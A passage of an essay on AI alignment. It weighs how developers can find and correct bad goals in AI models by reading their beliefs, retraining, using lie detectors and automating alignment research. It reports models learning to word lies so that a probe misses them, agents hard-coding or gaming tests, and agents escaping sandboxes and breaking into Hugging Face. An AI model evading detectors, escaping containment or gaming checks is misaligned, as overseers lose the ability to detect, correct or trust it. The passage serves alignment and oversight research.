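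Suppose the coding agent passes nearly all its tests. Its developers read its beliefs and find that it often submits work while expecting the bug to remain. From its probabilities and choices, they estimate w at about 0.8. They look for a cause and notice that training rewarded only passed tests. For the next version, they add tests that the agent never sees, so that hard-coding is no longer rewarded, and read the new agent's beliefs on fresh tasks. If w has dropped to 0.4, they have made progress, and if it hasn't dropped, they have learned that hidden tests are not enough.

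Nobody in this example has a theory of the agent's values, but the developers can tell from the readings of its beliefs whether to work on its goal or on its estimate of its own ability.

The reply gets stronger as the AI becomes more capable, because how to repair an AI is a question of fact, and a capable AI may have beliefs about it. Soares imagines a defender of truthful AI who would ask the AI, while any problem is still small, whether it is plotting to deceive anyone and, if so, how to fix that. The critics have granted that the AI would answer honestly, so its developers could learn any remedy it knew of.

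Developers already work roughly like this, with less reliable readings. In July 2026, OpenAI published examples of problems it had found while using a new model internally on long tasks, and of how it had addressed them. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

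### Rejecting a model or retraining it

When a reading of the model's beliefs shows a fault, developers can respond in three ways. They can reject the model and train another, keep training the same model while penalising whatever the detector flags until it flags nothing, or find the goal inside the network and edit it.

To compare rejecting with retraining, suppose 20% of training runs produce a model with a bad goal, and a detector flags 90% of bad models and 5% of good ones. Of 1,000 models, 200 are bad, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 good models.

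If the developers reject every flagged model and draw again, they choose from the 20 bad and 760 good models that pass. Their chance of ending up with a bad one is 20/780, or 2.6%.

If they instead train each flagged model until the alarm stops, the result depends on how many of the bad models the training repairs. Suppose it repairs half of the flagged bad models, and the other half stay bad but no longer trigger the alarm. Those 90 models, plus the 20 that the detector missed at the start, make 110 bad models out of 1,000, or 11%. This is better than 20%, but the alarm is now silent for all 1,000 models, so the developers can no longer use it to find the bad ones.

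Rejecting bad models and retraining can yield a good model only if the training method sometimes produces one. If every run shares the fault, developers who kept retraining would accept a bad model after about ten attempts, because the detector misses a tenth of bad models.

The same problem arises if the developers don't know whether their method is sound. Suppose a fifth of training methods are faulty, and that a faulty method always produces a bad goal while a sound one never does. Developers who rerun one method until a model passes will get a bad model 20% of the time, exactly as if they had no detector. If they switch to a new method after every alarm, the figure is again 2.6%. They would soon have good reason to switch, since two alarms in a row would make it about 99% likely that the method was faulty. So it is essential that the developers change the training after an alarm, and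 doing so helps only if some of the methods they might switch to work.

### Does training against a detector produce honesty or hiding?

The assumption that training repairs half of the flagged models and hides the other half from the detector was arbitrary. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) also argues, without giving numbers, that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect such training mostly to hide bad thoughts, add that developers might train an AI to fool itself, which resembles the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues warn about.

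In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave measured how often models in one setting learn to evade a lie detector instead of becoming honest. They built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks a model about background information it has. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The model can admit this or deny it.

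The researchers trained a probe to recognise lies and used it to help label the training data. The labels favoured a lie that the probe missed (worth 2) over the truth (worth 1), and the truth over a lie that the probe caught (worth −1). This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasant falsehood unless something alerts them to it. If the probe catches a share p of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will be caught earns on average

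2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which is less than the 1 it would earn for honesty whenever p is above a third.

But models trained by trying out their own answers mostly lied even when the probe caught well over a third of lies. When it caught fewer than about 70%, they lied in over 85% of their answers, and the probe missed nearly all of these lies, evidently because the models had learned which lies it would miss. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, a model trained the same way lied only 8% of the time.

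A strong penalty for drifting from the model's original, mostly honest behaviour also made honesty more likely. Training on fixed pairs of answers helped too, because the model never got to try a lie and see whether it worked. This training kept lying below 25% when the probes had realistic accuracy.

Cundy and Gleave's probe read the original model's activations as it processed the answers, not those of the model in training, so the trained models evaded it by wording their lies differently. With a very weak penalty for drifting from the original model, one model began every answer with the same cautious phrase about what initial reports suggested. Many of the lies that evaded the probe still got higher deception scores than honest answers did, but stayed below its threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

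The results suggest that training with a detector teaches hiding in some cases but not in others. They come from small models that earlier training had already made fairly honest, and from lies that the prompt directly contradicted. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with larger models. Probes get more accurate as models grow, but a larger model would probably need fewer successful lies to learn how to evade them. Goals are also harder to label than lies, so developers may not be able to build a goal detector accurate enough to avoid teaching models to hide their goals.

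### Keeping a detector in reserve

The natural answer to Yudkowsky's objection is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. Training against a detector adjusts the model in many small steps, each of which makes the detector slightly less likely to flag it, so if there is an easy way to evade the detector, training is likely to find it. Training does not adjust the model in this way to a detector that is kept out of it. Cundy and Gleave recommend such a check for anyone who trains with a lie detector.

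Suppose the developers in the example have a second detector that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. They can now combine the two:

| What the developers do | Bad models among those they accept |
|---|---|
| Accept every model | 20% |
| Train flagged models until the alarm stops | 11% |
| Reject models that one detector flags | 2.6% |
| Train against one detector, then reject with the other | 1.3% |
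| Reject models that either detector flags | 0.3% |

Rejecting with both detectors is safest here, though it wastes about 28% of the models, compared with 14% for the mixed policy. But if every run shares the fault, rejecting with both yields only bad models, however many runs the developers try. In that case the mixed policy does much better, because training against the first detector would repair 450 of the 1,000 models, and checking with the second would reduce the share of bad models among those accepted to about 11%. This is the best argument for training against some detectors, but it holds only if training actually repairs a good number of models and the developers still have a reliable detector that they haven't trained against.

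The check may be less reliable than it looks, because a model that learns to evade one probe may also evade another of the same kind that it never trained against. If the second detector caught only half of the models that were still bad after training, the mixed policy would leave 6.1% bad instead of 1.3%. Developers could estimate the size of this effect on models with planted goals, such as those in AuditBench, by training against one detection method and measuring how much worse the others became. If nobody had planted the goal, they would have no list of bad models to compare against.

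Checking models with a detector also makes it somewhat less useful as evidence. If developers try 50 training methods and keep the one that scores best on a reserved detector, they have applied some selection pressure toward fooling it, though far less than training on it would have. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of alignment, and argues that some are more useful in training and others in reserve. On this view, developers have to choose which indicators to give up as evidence, because how well they can measure alignment afterwards depends on which ones they left out of training.

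### Editing the goal directly

A developer who could change the goal itself would not need to train against a detector. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a capable AI contains a general search process, which takes a target and looks for ways to reach it, and that this process would work with a different target. He also assumes that the AI's internal concepts resemble human ones closely enough for people to find the concept they want, such as what the user intends. Developers would then locate the concept and the search process, and make the concept the search's target.

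Wentworth proposes making the AI aim at something it already understands, so access to its beliefs would contribute directly to changing its goal. A model that understands its users has a concept of what they want, whether or not it cares. When o3 said that its cheating was not what the user intended, it was presumably using such a concept. For the coding agent, the change might be as simple as setting w to 0.

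Wentworth describes the proposal as a true reduction of the alignment problem. It would solve the problem of getting an AI to adopt its developers' chosen target, but they would still have to choose a good one. He thinks "user intention" is probably an easier concept to find than "human values". He would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, because otherwise the AI could become misaligned before their first correction.

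Other researchers doubted in the comments that a trained AI would have a part like this. The chess program Stockfish searches through moves, but it relies on specialised shortcuts for judging which positions win. Most of those shortcuts would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. An edited AI might likewise pursue its new goal badly and lose out to unedited competitors. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the target is a useful guide wherever the target is. People also switch between very different tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

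This argument is about how future systems will work inside, and no experiment has settled it. If the coding agent is only a collection of habits, there is no w to set. Even if there is one, reading the agent's beliefs is not enough to find it. Developers would have to locate the goal and the machinery that uses it, then change the goal without damaging the rest. Current edits are much cruder. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues too strongly suppressed a pattern linked to cheating, their model began to read failing tests as passing. Retargeting is also less useful than other methods when the tools work only partly. A developer who can tell only that a model is thinking about pathogens can investigate or reject the model, but can't use that information to give it a better goal.

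### Faults that automated researchers have repaired

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning that something is wrong with an AI doesn't give engineers a way to fix it. Their example is hallucination, where a model makes things up. They say that no engineer understands which mechanisms cause it or could remove them. But developers may be able to fix a problem without understanding its cause, if they can try many fixes and measure which ones work.

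In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct faults in AI models. Each agent proposed a fix for a small open-weight model, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again, for up to two days. Five agents worked on each fault and shared their results. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

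The researchers scored a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that behaved well in 40% of cases before training and in 70% afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it failed to improve. They rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

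The agents made progress on all ten faults. In every case, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents did not know about. Nearly all the faults became less common in Petri, a tool in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, although the humans could not test and revise their ideas. An earlier project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also used an agent to reduce known faults such as sycophancy and political bias.

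One of the ten faults was hallucination, specifically making claims that a source does not support. The agents reduced it without finding the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody understands. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes reduce a fault without a theory of how to fix it.

None of the ten faults was a hidden goal. They included sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks could already measure. They contrast these with eliciting latent knowledge, where people struggle to tell whether a solution works. The study was first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later, narrower title describes the results better.

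Trial and error needs a score that improves only when the fault is reduced. For hallucination, researchers can compare the model's claims with the source. For a goal that the model conceals, the score would have to come from a detector or an audit, and an agent looking for training methods that improve this score would find ways to hide the goal as well as ways to remove it. Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when the agents worked on a single benchmark and their methods did not carry over to others. Using several benchmarks that measured the fault in different ways largely solved the problem, which suggests that developers dealing with hidden goals would also want several different kinds of detector.

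The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score, and this occasionally worked. This is the same mistake as rerunning a faulty training method until a model passes.

In a further trial closer to real development, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's alignment score in Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, a sensible use of a belief as a check. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve Petri results, so these scores are weaker evidence than results on a test it had never worked on. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive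 further training on other tasks.

Developers could also go wrong even if no AI had hidden goals or cheated. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when AI agents research questions whose answers are hard to check, their work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had repaired a model when they hadn't.

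### What the loop needs

For the loop to correct an AI's goals, developers need:

- readings that keep pace with the model
- faults that show before they do harm
- a remedy that they know or can find
- time for another round
- the willingness to stop when the alarm sounds.

Soares fears that sudden gains in capability could make the readings unreliable, but the correction loop itself could also do this. In the earlier example, one round of training against a detector cut the share of bad models from 20% to 11%. A second round with that detector would achieve nothing, because it no longer flags any of the remaining bad models. If the developers had a new detector for every round, each as good at catching the remaining bad models as the first had been, each round would multiply the share by 0.55, leaving about 6% after two rounds, 3.3% after three and 1.8% after four. So the loop can work even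 when half of the apparent repairs are fake, but developers would have to keep inventing detectors that work on models that have learned to evade all the previous ones. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Yudkowsky's main doubt is that some faults would appear too late to correct. An AI may not seriously consider overpowering its developers until it could expect to succeed, so before then there would be no such plan to read. He also expects some faults that developers suppress in weaker systems to return in more capable ones. Developers could try to provoke these faults early, in safe conditions, but he says this would work only if they could predict which faults were coming, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still worked on the dangerous system. If they failed the first time it really mattered, they would not be able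 to try again.

Belief access helps here more than Yudkowsky allows. An overseer who can read a plan as it forms can find some faults before the AI acts on them, including faults that would otherwise first show up as disasters. This only works if overseers respond before the AI acts. In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody reacted in time to reasoning that people could have read. But everyone recovered, and OpenAI got another chance to make corrections. That is some evidence that step-by-step correction can survive mistakes with current systems, but it is no reassurance about a system that could do irreversible damage.

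How long a round takes depends on when the fault arose. If it arose late in training, developers may be able to go back to an earlier version of the model. If it arose in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, they would have to repeat months of work. AI agents may shorten the search for remedies, as they did for Chen and colleagues, but they also speed up the development of new models, and Chen and colleagues worry that this effect will be larger. Half an hour of training was enough to test a remedy for the ten faults they studied, but a fault that appears only when an agent works for days would take many long runs to measure.

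### Do developers stop when the alarm sounds?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everyone will "just stop" when an alarm goes off. In 2026, two leading developers did stop some of their work:

| When | What prompted it | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
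| September | OpenAI researchers raised safety concerns | OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | No particular incident | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |

So developers do sometimes pause, contrary to the most pessimistic predictions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays for OpenAI's frontier research. But none of the pauses was complete. Fortune reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the summer, and Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its delay.

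We can learn less from these cases about how developers would respond to a reading of an AI's beliefs, because both of OpenAI's training pauses followed something a model had visibly done. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that we should expect this, because evidence from a model's internals will rarely convince people to take costly action. If that is right, access to an AI's beliefs could give developers an early warning that they would not act on until the model misbehaved. Redwood Research thinks such evidence would still be useful for developing remedies and might persuade some people at the AI company.

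By August, between its two training pauses, OpenAI had adopted a rule that links readings more closely to a decision to stop. Help Net Security describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has violated an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is close to what the loop requires, though it pauses one activity rather than the model's development. The rule will matter most when staff can't tell whether an alarm is real and pausing would delay an expensive training run.

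Stopping is only useful if developers then repair the fault. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring before it resumed training on 1 October. These were sensible repairs to the environment, but a model that can no longer find a way out may still have the goal that made it look for one.

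Outsiders also could not confirm that the repairs had worked. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research report that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

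The decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of rejecting a model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Whether this counts as a completed round of the loop depends on what OpenAI does next. If it trained Astra further until the model passed the same tests, those passes would be much weaker evidence than good results on new tests.

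Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's delay on 30 November, saying that it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. The delay was not a response to an alarm. The company will use the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. The wait gives the company time to check a model for faults before it can influence the next one. Two weeks would be enough to run many tests, but probably not to invent a new detector if the existing ones had stopped working.

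Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but one day's trading is weak evidence about what would happen if the company stopped for a year. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

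Competition limits what any one developer can achieve by stopping. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if one company refused to run a dangerous system, another would build one within a few years. Amodei accepts part of this argument and wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Under either rule, somebody would have to decide when a model was safe enough to continue, and a regulator relying on a detector would need to know whether the developer had trained the model against that detector.
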